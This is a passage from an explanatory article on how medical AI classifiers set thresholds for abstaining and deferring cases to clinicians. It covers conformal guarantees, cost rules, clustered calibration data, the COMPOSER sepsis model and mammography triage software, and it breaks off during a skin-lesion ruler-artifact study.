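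The guarantee does not cover accuracy on the accepted cases. If a model is wrong on 10% of familiar cases and its errors are spread evenly over all distances, it will also be wrong on 10% of the cases it accepts. The guarantee also does not cover how many unfamiliar cases the threshold catches, and using the model at a new hospital can break the exchangeability it depends on.

Many medical papers use conformal prediction to produce a set of possible diagnoses that contains the true one at a chosen rate. In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, a set containing both of two cancer subtypes counts as an abstention. The chosen rate covers all patients, including those with abstentions, so definite answers can be wrong more often than the rate suggests. Suppose the rate is 90%, and 60 of 100 patients get a set with both subtypes. Those 60 sets must contain the true subtype,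 so all ten permitted misses can fall on the other 40 patients, and one in four definite answers could be wrong.

One test in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* used tissue slides to predict whether brain tumors had a mutation in an IDH gene. The error limit was 5%, but 9.6% of the mutation calls that standard conformal prediction selected for action were wrong.

### A limit on reviews

Sometimes staffing determines the threshold. If a department takes 400 X-rays a day and its radiologists can recheck 20, it sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of recent uncertainty scores. This percentile is calculated the same way as one based on familiar cases, but the recent scores include whatever unusual cases the department receives.

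This rule controls the workload but not the error rate. If a new portable unit produces 60 unusual X-rays in one day, software with a fixed threshold sends the radiologists far more than 20 X-rays. If the software sends only the 20 with the highest scores, at least 40 of the unusual X-rays go unchecked.

### Youden's J

If past predictions are marked right or wrong, a developer can look for an uncertainty score threshold that separates the two. Youden's J measures this separation as the score's sensitivity to errors plus its specificity, minus 1. The developer computes J at every candidate threshold and picks the threshold with the highest J.

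Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and gets 20 wrong. A low threshold flags 18 of the errors and 196 correct predictions, for a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 80% and a Youden's J of 0.70. A higher threshold flags 12 errors and 49 correct predictions, for a J of 0.55. Maximizing J therefore favors the low threshold, which catches six more errors but adds 147 needless reviews, or about 25 for each extra error caught.

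J leaves out the harm an error does, so it can't show whether that is a good trade. But because it weights the two rates equally, it counts one missed error as much as 980/20 = 49 needless reviews. If the model had made 100 errors instead of 20, a missed error would count as much as only nine. It's hard to see why a missed diagnosis should matter less because the model misses more of them.

### A separate cutoff for each organ

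A hospital that cares most about missed errors can set a target sensitivity first and accept the resulting workload. If it has 50 known failures and a 90% target, it sets the threshold just below the 45th-highest score among those failures.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a related rule in radiotherapy for prostate cancer. When treatment is adapted to each day's MRI scan, clinicians check the outlines of the prostate and nearby organs while the patient waits on the table. Yan and colleagues trained a model to label the outline on each slice as acceptable or in need of revision. The model scores each slice 30 times, switching off a random part of its last layers each time, and averages the probabilities. The uncertainty score is the entropy of that average, which ranges from 0 for certainty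 to 1 for an even split. This score is calculated from the model's output, but the rule would also work with a distance.

For each organ, Yan and colleagues sorted the predictions on 31 validation patients from most to least certain. Moving down the list, they tracked sensitivity, the share of bad outlines that the model correctly labeled for revision, and set the cutoff where it first dropped below 98%. Predictions less certain than the cutoff go to a clinician. The table shows the results on 31 other patients.

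| Organ | Uncertainty cutoff | Slices accepted | Sensitivity on accepted slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.92 | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Rectum | 0.81 | 94.7% | 97.9% |
| Femoral heads | 0.98 | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Urethra | 1.00 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Bladder | 0.77 | 93.5% | 98.1% |
| Penile bulb | 0.92 | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Cauda equina | 0.82 | 91.2% | 98.0% |

The model reached the target for the urethra without abstaining. The same cutoff would have left its sensitivity for the bladder at 96.9%.

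Because the prostate is the target of the radiation, Yan and colleagues propose a stricter cutoff for it, with a sensitivity of 100% on the validation patients. This lowers the cutoff from 0.92 to 0.11, which means the model must assign its label a probability of about 98.5%, up from about 67%. In the test, the strict cutoff let no bad prostate outline through, but the share of slices for review rose from 3.2% to 33.9%, or about 185 more slices to catch roughly four more bad outlines.

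A sensitivity target is reliable only if the failures used to test it resemble real ones. Yan and colleagues created failures by shifting, growing, shrinking or roughening approved outlines by about two pixels (6 mm), and half of their test slices were deliberately faulty. Real failures are probably rarer and may look different.

### When an error costs 50 reviews

The cost rule weighs the harm of an error against the burden of a review. Suppose a hospital judges one error to be as bad as 50 reviews. If the chance of error on a case is $p$, answering has an expected loss of $50p$ reviews, and deferring has a loss of one review. The model should therefore defer when $50p > 1$, that is, when the chance of error exceeds 2%. At a 4% chance of error, for example, answering has an expected loss of two reviews, so deferring has the lower loss.

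This assumes the clinician is always right. If clinicians would get 3% of such cases wrong, the expected loss from deferring is $1 + 50 \times 0.03 = 2.5$ reviews, and the threshold rises to 5%.

The rule needs a probability of error, and a distance isn't one. A squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 could go with an error rate of 1% in one model and 30% in another. The developer therefore has to map distances to error rates observed in past cases. In a hypothetical example with 3,500 labeled cases, the mapping could look like this:

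| Distance | Cases | Wrong predictions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 5 to 10 | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 10 to 15 | 400 | 14 | 3.5% |
| Over 15 | 100 | 9 | 9.0% |

The error rate passes 2% at a distance of 10, so the threshold is 10. The model then defers 500 cases and makes 22 errors on the rest. Counting each error as 50 reviews, the total is 500 + 22 × 50 = 1,600 reviews. The total would be 2,000 with a threshold of 5, 1,900 with a threshold of 15, and 2,250 if the model never deferred.

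A fitted curve can replace the table. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) fitted a logistic regression on 1,000 labeled everyday photographs to estimate the probability of error from output confidence, entropy and a simple feature distance. Including the distance lowered the AUROC for ranking errors from 0.92 to 0.88. All the photographs were of the familiar kind, where a distance is least useful.

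The error rates in such a mapping come from past cases, and few of those cases may lie at large distances, where the decision matters most. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) credits Chow with working out the best trade-off between errors and rejections, but Chow's result assumes the probabilities are known. How heavily to weigh each type of error is also open to dispute. Few clinicians would weigh a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.

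### Bounding the error rate among answered cases

A hospital might prefer to limit the selective risk, for example by requiring that at most 5% of the model's answers are wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method for this. The developer supplies a finished classifier, a score, a target error rate, a confidence level and a labeled calibration set. At each candidate threshold, the software counts the accepted cases and the errors among them, then computes an upper bound on the true error rate. It looks for the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping the bound under the target.

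Labelling takes the most work in this method. Every calibration case needs a correct diagnosis to compare with the model's answer, whereas a percentile threshold can be set from the scores alone.

The bound is necessary because a small sample can look good by luck. The usual choice, the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still turn up 5% of the time. When $m$ accepted cases contain no errors, it solves $(1-p)^m = 0.05$. With 300 accepted cases,

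$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If a system gives 300 answers without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true error rate is still about 1%. One error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. When there are no errors, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 accepted cases without an error. For a serious and rare failure, many hospitals will not have enough labeled cases to show that a threshold works.

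When many thresholds are tried, the best one is more likely to have done well by chance. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, and corrected for this by dividing the allowed 5% chance of a wrong bound among them. With that correction, 300 cases without an error support an upper bound on the error rate no tighter than 2.9%.

The correction has a large effect when there is little labeled data. To certify a 5% error rate from 250 labeled photographs, a threshold had to accept at least 171 of them without an error, and no threshold on the distance score did. With 1,000 labels, a threshold on the entropy of the output met the target. It accepted 85% of new photographs, and 2% of the answers for those were wrong. This error rate was well below 5% because a threshold with a true error rate close to 5% would rarely have passed the test. *Learn then Test* (2021),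 which treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test, used 5,000 labeled photographs in its example, for a much looser target of 15%.

Zitnik Lab's method, StratCP, controls a slightly different quantity, the expected share of wrong predictions among the patients it selects for action. In the brain tumor test that share was 4.6%, within the 5% limit that standard conformal prediction had exceeded. The method requires expert-labeled cases from the setting where the hospital will use the model. For patients it defers, StratCP gives the clinician a set of possible diagnoses. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so it calibrates the sets only on past cases it would have deferred.

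*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends this kind of control beyond classification errors to numerical errors, such as the squared difference between a predicted and an actual health outcome.

### 3,600 cells from 30 slides

All these bounds treat calibration cases as separate pieces of evidence, but medical data often come in clusters. The malaria detector's calibration set had about 3,600 cells, which sounds ample, but they came from only 30 slides. Cells on one slide share the same stain and lighting, so if the detector fails on one of them it will probably fail on others. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

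$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(\bar{m}-1)\rho}$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average number of cells per slide and $\rho$ is the correlation between cells on the same slide. With 120 cells per slide and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,600 cells are worth about 280 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 30. He and colleagues did not estimate the correlation. They tested the consequences directly.

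Their test measured the detector's error rate on blurred and noisy images and did not involve abstention. They wanted to certify that cleaning up the images with a program reduces the error rate, which was 23.9% without it. Treating the cells as independent gave an upper bound of 5.4%, which seemed to certify the reduction. They then divided the slides at random 200 times and checked the bound each time. It should have held in at least 190 of the divisions but held in only 40.

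To correct for clustering, He and colleagues averaged the errors on each slide and computed the bound from the 30 averages. The bound rose to 25.2% and held in all 200 divisions. Averaged over three training runs, it was 26.6%, above 23.9%, so the evidence no longer showed that the clean-up program helped. They estimate that certifying it would take 38 slides; more cells from the same 30 would not be enough. The 200 divisions all reuse one small pool of slides, so even the corrected result is weak evidence about slides from elsewhere.

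The abstention threshold was less affected. When every cell counted equally, the share of familiar cells accepted fell below 95% in 98 of the 200 divisions, roughly as expected for a threshold that aims for 95% on average. When every slide counted equally, the share fell below 95% in only nine. He and colleagues therefore report the threshold's cell-level performance as a measurement, without claiming a guarantee.

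The same problem arises whenever one patient contributes several samples. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* recommends calibrating by patient, because treating several coughs from one person as independent can make the guarantee misleading. The radiotherapy study also has clustered data, since its 224 approved prostate slices came from 31 validation patients. Samples can also be clustered by site. A calibration set of 3,000 X-rays from three hospitals may describe those hospitals well, but it contains only three examples of how hospitals differ.

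### Two cutoffs and a middle band

With two cutoffs on the model's risk score instead of one, a system can refer patients who score in between to a clinician rather than give every patient a yes or no. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this method called SA-ROC (safety-aware receiver operating characteristic). Clinicians choose a minimum positive predictive value (the share of positive calls that are correct) for ruling a disease in, and a minimum negative predictive value (the share of negative calls that are correct) for ruling it out. The software then searches past cases for the lowest score above which positive calls meet the first target, and the highest score below which negative calls meet the second. The scores between these cutoffs form the gray zone.

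A hospital can also set one of the two targets and the largest gray zone its staff can handle, and the software finds the best value for the other target. Or it can assign a value to each of five outcomes (the two kinds of correct call, the two kinds of error, and a deferral), and the software finds the pair of cutoffs with the highest total value. This is the cost rule with separate weights for a missed disease and a false alarm. When Kim and colleagues set values for a policy that treats a missed cancer as unacceptable, the best pair of cutoffs did not rule out cancer in any patient.

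Kim and colleagues tried the method on two commercial mammography programs with 1,000 past mammograms, 400 of which showed cancer. The first program had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.88. But with a target of no missed cancers, the second ruled out 290 women and the first only 167. The rule-out cutoff for that target is the lowest score of any woman with cancer, so a single unusual case can move it a long way. They acknowledge that cutoffs at such strict targets can be unstable.

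The disease rate, which was 40% in this test, also affects whether a cutoff meets its target. If only 1% of women had cancer, as might happen in ordinary screening, a rule-in cutoff that barely met a 95% target in this test would have a positive predictive value of about 22%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

A 95% reliability target is an average over all patients above the cutoff, so calls for the patients closest to the cutoff can be much less reliable. If calls are 99% reliable for 90 patients and 60% reliable for the ten nearest the cutoff, the average is still about 95%. The cost rule would treat those ten separately and send them for review.

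Sending cases to a clinician helps only if the clinician does better on them than the model. In the mammography scenarios in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), the AI alone was considerably more accurate than radiologists alone. Radiologists who worked with two cutoffs did better than radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone.

Both cutoffs in SA-ROC apply to the model's own risk score, so the design can't catch a confident error on an unfamiliar case. If the model gave an X-ray with edema a score of 2%, it would rule the patient out, and no radiologist would be required to look at the image. Catching this error requires another cutoff on an internal signal, which would have to be set using its own percentile, sensitivity target or error mapping.

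## A sepsis model that rejects unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, combines a threshold on its risk score with a threshold on an internal signal. Nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began receiving its alerts in December 2022. Its developers have published the design and the results.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for about one in three hospital deaths, according to *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the prediction model COMPOSER. Antibiotics and fluids work better when started early, but early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate are also common in patients without sepsis, so prediction models tend to raise many false alarms. COMPOSER is designed to reduce these by abstaining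 when a patient's data look unfamiliar and labeling the case "indeterminate".

### From a patient's record to 40 features

Every hour, COMPOSER takes in 34 vital signs and lab results, their recent trends, and six background variables such as age and time in hospital. Hospitals don't repeat most blood tests every hour, so many of these values are old. The software carries the last result forward, and if a patient has no result yet, it fills in an average.

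The first layer reduces the influence of old values by multiplying each one by a weight:

$$f(\delta,\alpha) = 2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha^2\delta/24}}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the age of the value in hours, and $\alpha$ is a constant the network learns for each variable. A new result has a weight of 1. If $\alpha$ is 1, a day-old result has a weight of 0.54 and a two-day-old result 0.24. Because the inputs are standardized so that zero is average, an old abnormal result gradually fades toward normal.

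This design accounts for the age of a result without letting the network learn directly from how often staff order the test. Test frequency would help predict sepsis because sicker patients get more tests. But ordering habits differ between hospitals, so a model that relied on them might do badly elsewhere.

A hidden layer called the encoder then turns the inputs into 40 features, which COMPOSER compares with those of stored patients. If the case passes this comparison, another small network uses the same features to compute a risk score between 0 and 1.

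### Comparison with stored patients

COMPOSER keeps two equally large sets of training cases, one septic and one non-septic. Each stored case is one hour of a patient's stay. For a new case $z$, the software computes the cosine similarity with every stored case in a set and adds up the results:

$$s(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{z\cdot z_j}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software also computes this sum for each stored case, comparing it with the other stored cases and the new one. The p-value is the share of stored cases whose sum is as low as the new case's or lower:

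$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \le s(z)\}}{M}$$

Suppose each set has 1,000 cases. If 30 septic cases have sums at or below the new patient's, the p-value for the septic set is 0.03, which is under the cutoff of 0.05. COMPOSER then checks the non-septic set. If the p-value there is 0.12, the case passes, because it has to resemble only one of the two sets. If that p-value is 0.04 instead, the case is indeterminate.

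COMPOSER stores individual cases, as a nearest-neighbor score does, but it adds up a new case's similarities to all of them, so the score depends only on the angle between the new case and the set's average direction. Like the Mahalanobis distance, the score can therefore miss a gap between clusters. Suppose the septic cases form two tight clusters, 40 degrees to either side of a line. A new case on the line has no stored case near it, but its similarity to each is 0.77. A stored case has a similarity of about 1 to its own cluster and 0.17 to the other, which averages 0.59. The new case would therefore get a p-value of 1, the most typical score possible.

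### Alarm performance at two hospitals

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on past records from 515,720 patients at UC San Diego Health and Emory University Hospital. They used about 93,000 of the San Diego patients for training. Most of the test patients, about 376,000, came from Emory.

They set the alarm thresholds at risk scores of 0.561 in intensive care and 0.414 in the emergency department to give 80% sensitivity on the San Diego training data, and they used the same thresholds at Emory. In the table, sensitivity and positive predictive value are for hourly predictions, and the last column shows the share of septic patients who had at least one alarm in time. The "later" rows cover San Diego patients admitted from August 2019 to February 2020.

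| Unit | Septic hours | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Septic patients caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego intensive care | 4.1% | 80.1% | 38.0% | 91.6% |
| San Diego intensive care, later | 3.6% | 79.3% | 35.5% | 92.3% |
| Emory intensive care | 2.9% | 78.9% | 24.3% | 91.3% |
| San Diego emergency | 4.7% | 78.1% | 20.1% | 95.6% |
| San Diego emergency, later | 5.5% | 80.0% | 20.8% | 96.0% |
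| Emory emergency | 2.7% | 70.5% | 13.4% | 90.5% |

Emory's lower sepsis rate partly explains its lower positive predictive values. The lower rate alone would have reduced the value from 38% to about 30% in intensive care and from 20% to about 12% in the emergency department. That is more than half of the drop in intensive care and all of it in the emergency department. The lower rate does not explain why sensitivity in Emory's emergency department fell to 70.5%.

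Some of the false alarms may still have been useful. About half were for patients who developed sepsis after the 48-hour limit for a correct alarm or who had another serious problem within 72 hours, such as a suspected infection without organ damage or a need for mechanical ventilation.

### Why a 0.05 cutoff rejects more than 5%

Overall, COMPOSER rejected about 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours, with higher rates in intensive care. Each range below covers three groups of test patients.

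| Unit | Non-septic hours rejected | Septic hours rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6% to 27.8% | 12.4% to 13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6% to 16.1% | 6.5% to 9.9% |

If the stored cases were a random sample of familiar patients, a cutoff of 0.05 would reject at most about 5% of familiar cases. The rate should be lower here, because COMPOSER rejects a case only if it matches neither set.

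Shashikumar and colleagues selected the stored cases by how much data was missing and how far the model's risk score was from the true outcome. They tried different limits on both and kept the limits that gave the highest F2 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value but gives more weight to sensitivity. The stored patients therefore tend to have fairly complete records and accurate risk scores. An ordinary patient who is missing several blood tests can look unusual next to them, even if the training data included many similar patients. The stored cases were also part of the encoder's training data, which may make new cases look slightly less typical by comparison.

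Differences between hospitals can't be the main cause. Each range includes a test group of San Diego patients chosen at random from the same admissions as the training patients. Even in that group, COMPOSER rejected at least 13.6% of non-septic hours in the emergency department and 24.6% in intensive care.

The 0.05 cutoff does not give the usual conformal guarantee. The developers effectively set the rejection rate when they used known outcomes to choose which patients to store. Another hospital would have to run COMPOSER on its own patients to learn how often the model abstains.

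In the median test group, COMPOSER rejected every septic hour for only 1.1% of septic patients. It reassesses patients every hour, so it may reject a patient at noon and accept them at one o'clock, once new lab results arrive.

Patients with missing results may be the ones who most need a warning. *The impact of laboratory data missingness on sepsis diagnosis timeliness* (Lam, Boussina and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,985 patients with sepsis at UC San Diego. Nearly half of those in the emergency department had no recorded sign of organ failure until after clinicians suspected sepsis. In the six hours before that suspicion, these patients were missing an average of 4.2 of the five lab results used to identify organ failure, compared with 2.8 for the others. The study did not examine COMPOSER's rejections, but a rule that favors complete records could abstain more often on patients like these.

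### What reduced the false alarms

Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network that used the same clinical variables. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced 85.5% fewer false alarms (0.043 versus 0.296 per patient per hour). For a 20-bed unit, that means about one false alarm an hour instead of six. In Emory's emergency department, COMPOSER produced 77.9% fewer false alarms (0.038 versus 0.172 per patient per hour).

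The positive predictive values barely differed, however. In Emory's intensive care units, the value was 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the plain network. The 23.0% figure is hard to reconcile with the plain network's specificity of 67%, which means that it raised false alarms in 33% of non-septic hours. Because only about 3% of hours were septic, a network with that specificity could have a positive predictive value of at most about 9%. Specificity and positive predictive value were probably calculated by counting alarms in different ways, perhaps because the evaluation silenced the model for six hours after each alarm. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

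It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from abstaining. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to labeling unfamiliar cases as indeterminate. But the plain network also lacked the layer that discounts old results, and COMPOSER's training settings list a "domain classifier", a component that engineers often use to make features more alike across data sources. The paper's main text reports no ablation that removes only the rejection step.

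The published rates are consistent with rejection preventing many false alarms or almost none. In Emory's intensive care units, the plain network raised false alarms in 33% of non-septic hours and COMPOSER in 9%, a difference of 24 percentage points. COMPOSER rejected at least 24.6% of non-septic hours. If nearly all of those hours would otherwise have produced false alarms, rejection could explain the whole difference. But if most of them had so little data that their risk scores would have been low anyway, rejection prevented few false alarms, and the other design changes produced most of the reduction.

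COMPOSER had mixed results against a commercial sepsis alert from Epic, which makes the hospital's record software. In San Diego's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, the two had nearly the same false alarm rate, 0.047 for COMPOSER and 0.050 for Epic's alert, and Epic's had the higher positive predictive value, 35.9% compared with 20.8%. But COMPOSER's alarms came earlier there, a median of 2.1 hours before the order for antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

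### Use in two emergency departments

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how UC San Diego Health put COMPOSER into use. Physicians first reviewed its output in a silent trial, and the developers adjusted the algorithm in response. After the launch, nurses saw an alert when they opened the chart of a patient whose risk score was above the threshold. The alert listed the main reasons for the score, and the nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a physician immediately.

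The system produced an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Boussina and colleagues studied 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the launch and 1,152 from the five months after it. In the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the earlier months had forecast 11.4%, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 additional survivors. Staff also completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a forecast of 48.4%.

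More than half of the estimated fall in mortality depends on the forecast. Mortality averaged 10.3% before the launch and fell by only 0.8 points afterward. The other 1.1 points come from the forecast that it would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible, because the later period began in December and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But the study did not include an emergency department without COMPOSER over the same months, so it could not confirm this.

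Mortality fell significantly at the safety-net hospital, which serves patients with few other options, but did not change significantly at the specialist referral center. If the alert itself saved lives, both hospitals should have seen some benefit, although a real effect at one of them could have been too small to detect over five months.

The number of alerts also raises the question of whether they alone could have saved 22 lives. At 235 a month, there were about 1,100 alerts during the study. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) found that COMPOSER had a positive predictive value of 25% in a 2024 test. Their paper, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, introduces COMPOSER-LLM, a version that also reads clinical notes in uncertain cases. If a similar share of the earlier alerts were correct, only about 280 concerned patients with sepsis.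 To save 22 of them, the alerts would have had to reduce their mortality by about eight percentage points, a large effect for a notification. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alerts may also have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. The training and frequent feedback that nurses received as part of the launch could have had the same effect.

Even if COMPOSER saved lives, the study can't show that abstaining contributed, because it compares care with COMPOSER's alerts to care without them. To isolate the effect of abstention, the hospital would have had to also run a version that scored every patient. All the patients in the study also had sepsis, while abstention is mainly meant to prevent false alarms for patients who don't. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the effects on those patients, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Fewer false alarms may have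 led nurses to take the remaining alerts more seriously, but the study did not test this.

The developers have a financial interest in the results. Lam and colleagues disclose that Boussina, Shashikumar and Shamim Nemati, who worked on both studies, co-founded Healcisio, a company that sells decision-support tools.

### What happens to an indeterminate case

COMPOSER raises no alert for a case it rejects as indeterminate, because an alert requires a risk score above the threshold and rejected cases don't get a score. It therefore abstains without deferring to a clinician, since nothing prompts one to look at the patient.

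In Physician's Weekly, Nemati compares this to a physician who isn't sure and waits for more data. That physician knows the question is still open and can order another test, but a nurse who sees no alert cannot tell whether the patient has a low risk score or COMPOSER was unable to judge. UC San Diego Health (2024) quotes Nemati as saying that the system also sends no alert if other conditions explain the pattern with higher confidence.

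Before the launch, Shashikumar and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score. They also warned that a patient with many missing results could get a low score, which would create a false sense of confidence. They argued that flagging such a patient as indeterminate might prevent this. That benefit depends on clinicians seeing the flag.

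They suggested sorting indeterminate cases by whether the underlying risk score was high or low and by how much data was missing. Each category could then have its own recommendation. A patient with a high score and few recent results might need a blood test soon, while one with a low score and complete data might need no action. They also proposed tracking the share of indeterminate cases by week or month, so that a rise could prompt a review of the model. Boussina and colleagues describe monitoring the live system differently, by tracking the median of each input and checking sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks.

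The system scores patients hourly, so many abstentions may last only an hour or two. That is still a long time in an emergency department, where half of COMPOSER's alarms in the earlier test came no more than 2.1 hours before the order for antibiotics.

### What other products rely on

Other medical products abstain without using an internal signal, often by checking the quality of the input. For example, IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, checks whether the images are good enough to analyze. If they aren't, the operator has to retake them. This catches blurred or badly framed photographs, but a sharp photograph can still show a disease that was missing from the training data.

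Breast-screening software tends to rely on output scores. The Berlin company Vara says that more than 60% of Germany's organized breast-screening program uses its software, which follows the two-cutoff design from the previous section. According to *PRAIM Studie* (2025), a paper on its use in that program, the software tags mammograms it rates as highly unsuspicious as "normal", and a separate feature called the safety net picks out those it rates as highly suspicious. Radiologists read the rest without a suggestion from the software. Vara (2026) describes this as automating very confident assessments and deferring more difficult ones to the radiologist.

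In that version, radiologists still read the mammograms tagged as normal, but some newer systems remove this step. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports on a trial with 31,301 women in which software labeled 19,917 exams, or 64%, as normal without any human reading. The software selected these exams because it rated them as low risk. That rating is again an output score, so no radiologist would catch a confident error.

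Vara's software now has European certification to work this way, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The company has added a monitoring system that sets the cutoff for each site and tracks daily performance signals and changes in mammography equipment. If the signals move outside set limits, radiologists there go back to reading every exam. This could catch a new machine that affects many scores at once, but it would be much less likely to catch one unusual cancer on a familiar machine, because a single exam hardly changes the figures for a whole site.

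## Whether internal signals catch diagnostic errors that confidence misses

The COMPOSER studies didn't compare internal signals with output confidence, so they can't show whether an internal signal catches errors that confidence would miss. Researchers have made that comparison on stored medical images, but there is less evidence from patient records. In most of the image tests, internal signals were better than confidence at spotting unfamiliar cases but no better, and often worse, at spotting wrong predictions.

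### Confident answers far from the training data

The argument for internal signals is that a model can be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues found this with the surgical-instrument classifier described earlier, which they had trained on video of gallbladder operations. Its confidence averaged 79% when it labeled an instrument in familiar video a grasper, and 94% when it gave that label to frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs, which involve other instruments.

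A rule that abstains on low confidence would accept the label "grasper" more readily in the pig operations than in the operations the classifier was trained on. On the pig frames, scores based on the classifier's output had an average AUROC of 0.34 for detecting unfamiliar images, which is worse than guessing. The features of these frames mostly lay near the grasper cluster, so the classifier may use that label for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class.

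There is also a theoretical reason, which Anthony and Kamnitsas cite. Many image networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Very far from the training data, such a network behaves like a straight-line function, so the gap between its class scores keeps growing with distance, and its confidence grows too. In the earlier sheet-of-paper example, confidence in the portable X-ray would rise from 98% to 99.97% if the image were twice as far from the boundary. However, an X-ray from a new machine may not be far enough from the training data for the theory to apply.

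### Unfamiliar cases that the model gets right

However, an unfamiliar image can still be easy to classify. The surgical-video test also included photographs of polyps in the bowel. The classifier labeled these "no instrument" with higher confidence than it had on familiar frames, presumably correctly for many of them. A score that flags these photographs detects novelty well but prevents few errors.

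Models also make many mistakes on familiar cases, and even a perfect novelty detector would flag none of them. The three classifiers in that comparison had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.82 on familiar test images (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect).

How much a novelty detector helps depends on how much worse the model does on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a model reads 900 familiar X-rays and 100 unfamiliar ones. Its error rate on the familiar X-rays is 5%, and a detector separates the two groups perfectly. The table shows what the hospital gains from deferring the 100 unfamiliar X-rays.

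| Error rate on unfamiliar X-rays | Errors caught | Correct answers deferred | Failure-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 of 50 | 95 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 20 of 65 | 80 | 0.61 |
| 60% | 60 of 105 | 40 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 100 of 145 | 0 | 0.84 |

Even if the model is wrong four times as often on unfamiliar X-rays, a perfect novelty detector has a failure-detection AUROC of only 0.61. The last row describes patients whose disease isn't among the model's classes, so any answer is wrong. Real distance scores miss some unfamiliar cases, but they also vary among familiar ones and may catch some errors there. Therefore, only a test on data can show which score is better.

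### Rulers on skin photographs

In the ruler study mentioned earlier, Anthony and Kamnitsas measured both abilities on the same images. They hand-sorted a public set of skin photographs into 1,403 without a ruler and 250 with one. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 to tell moles from other lesions on 90% of the photographs without rulers, and kept the other 10% as familiar test cases. A second task used breast ultrasound images, 552 without written annotations and 228 with them. Rulers and annotations carry no useful information about the disease, so a good classifier should ignore them.

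The study tested 16 scores, 12 computed from the output and four from hidden features. The table compares the most common score of each type, averaged over five training runs.

| Images and network | Spotting the artifact: confidence | Spotting the artifact: Mahalanobis | Spotting errors: confidence | Spotting errors: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
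| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet-18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

In every comparison, the distance score was better than confidence at detecting artifacts and worse at detecting errors. On skin photographs with ResNet-18, its AUROC for errors was only 0.019 lower, and with at most about 390 test images, a gap that small could be due to chance. On ultrasound the gap was much larger, and the distance score was barely better than guessing. Confidence was not a strong error detector either, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.66.

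Averaging confidence across several trained copies of the network hardly improved error detection on the skin photographs, with an AUROC of 0.642 compared with 0.640 for a single ResNet-18.

The distances came from an early layer, which suits detecting rulers but may be less suitable for detecting diagnostic errors. Anthony and Kamnitsas say that the distance score predicted errors poorly at every layer they tried, but they don't publish those results.

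### What happened when they removed the ruler

They next tested whether the artifacts had changed the diagnoses. For each of the 478 images with a ruler or annotation, they marked the artifact's pixels by hand, replaced them with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. They did not use an image-generating model because it could have added a new artifact or changed the true diagnosis. They then ran the classifier on both versions of each image.

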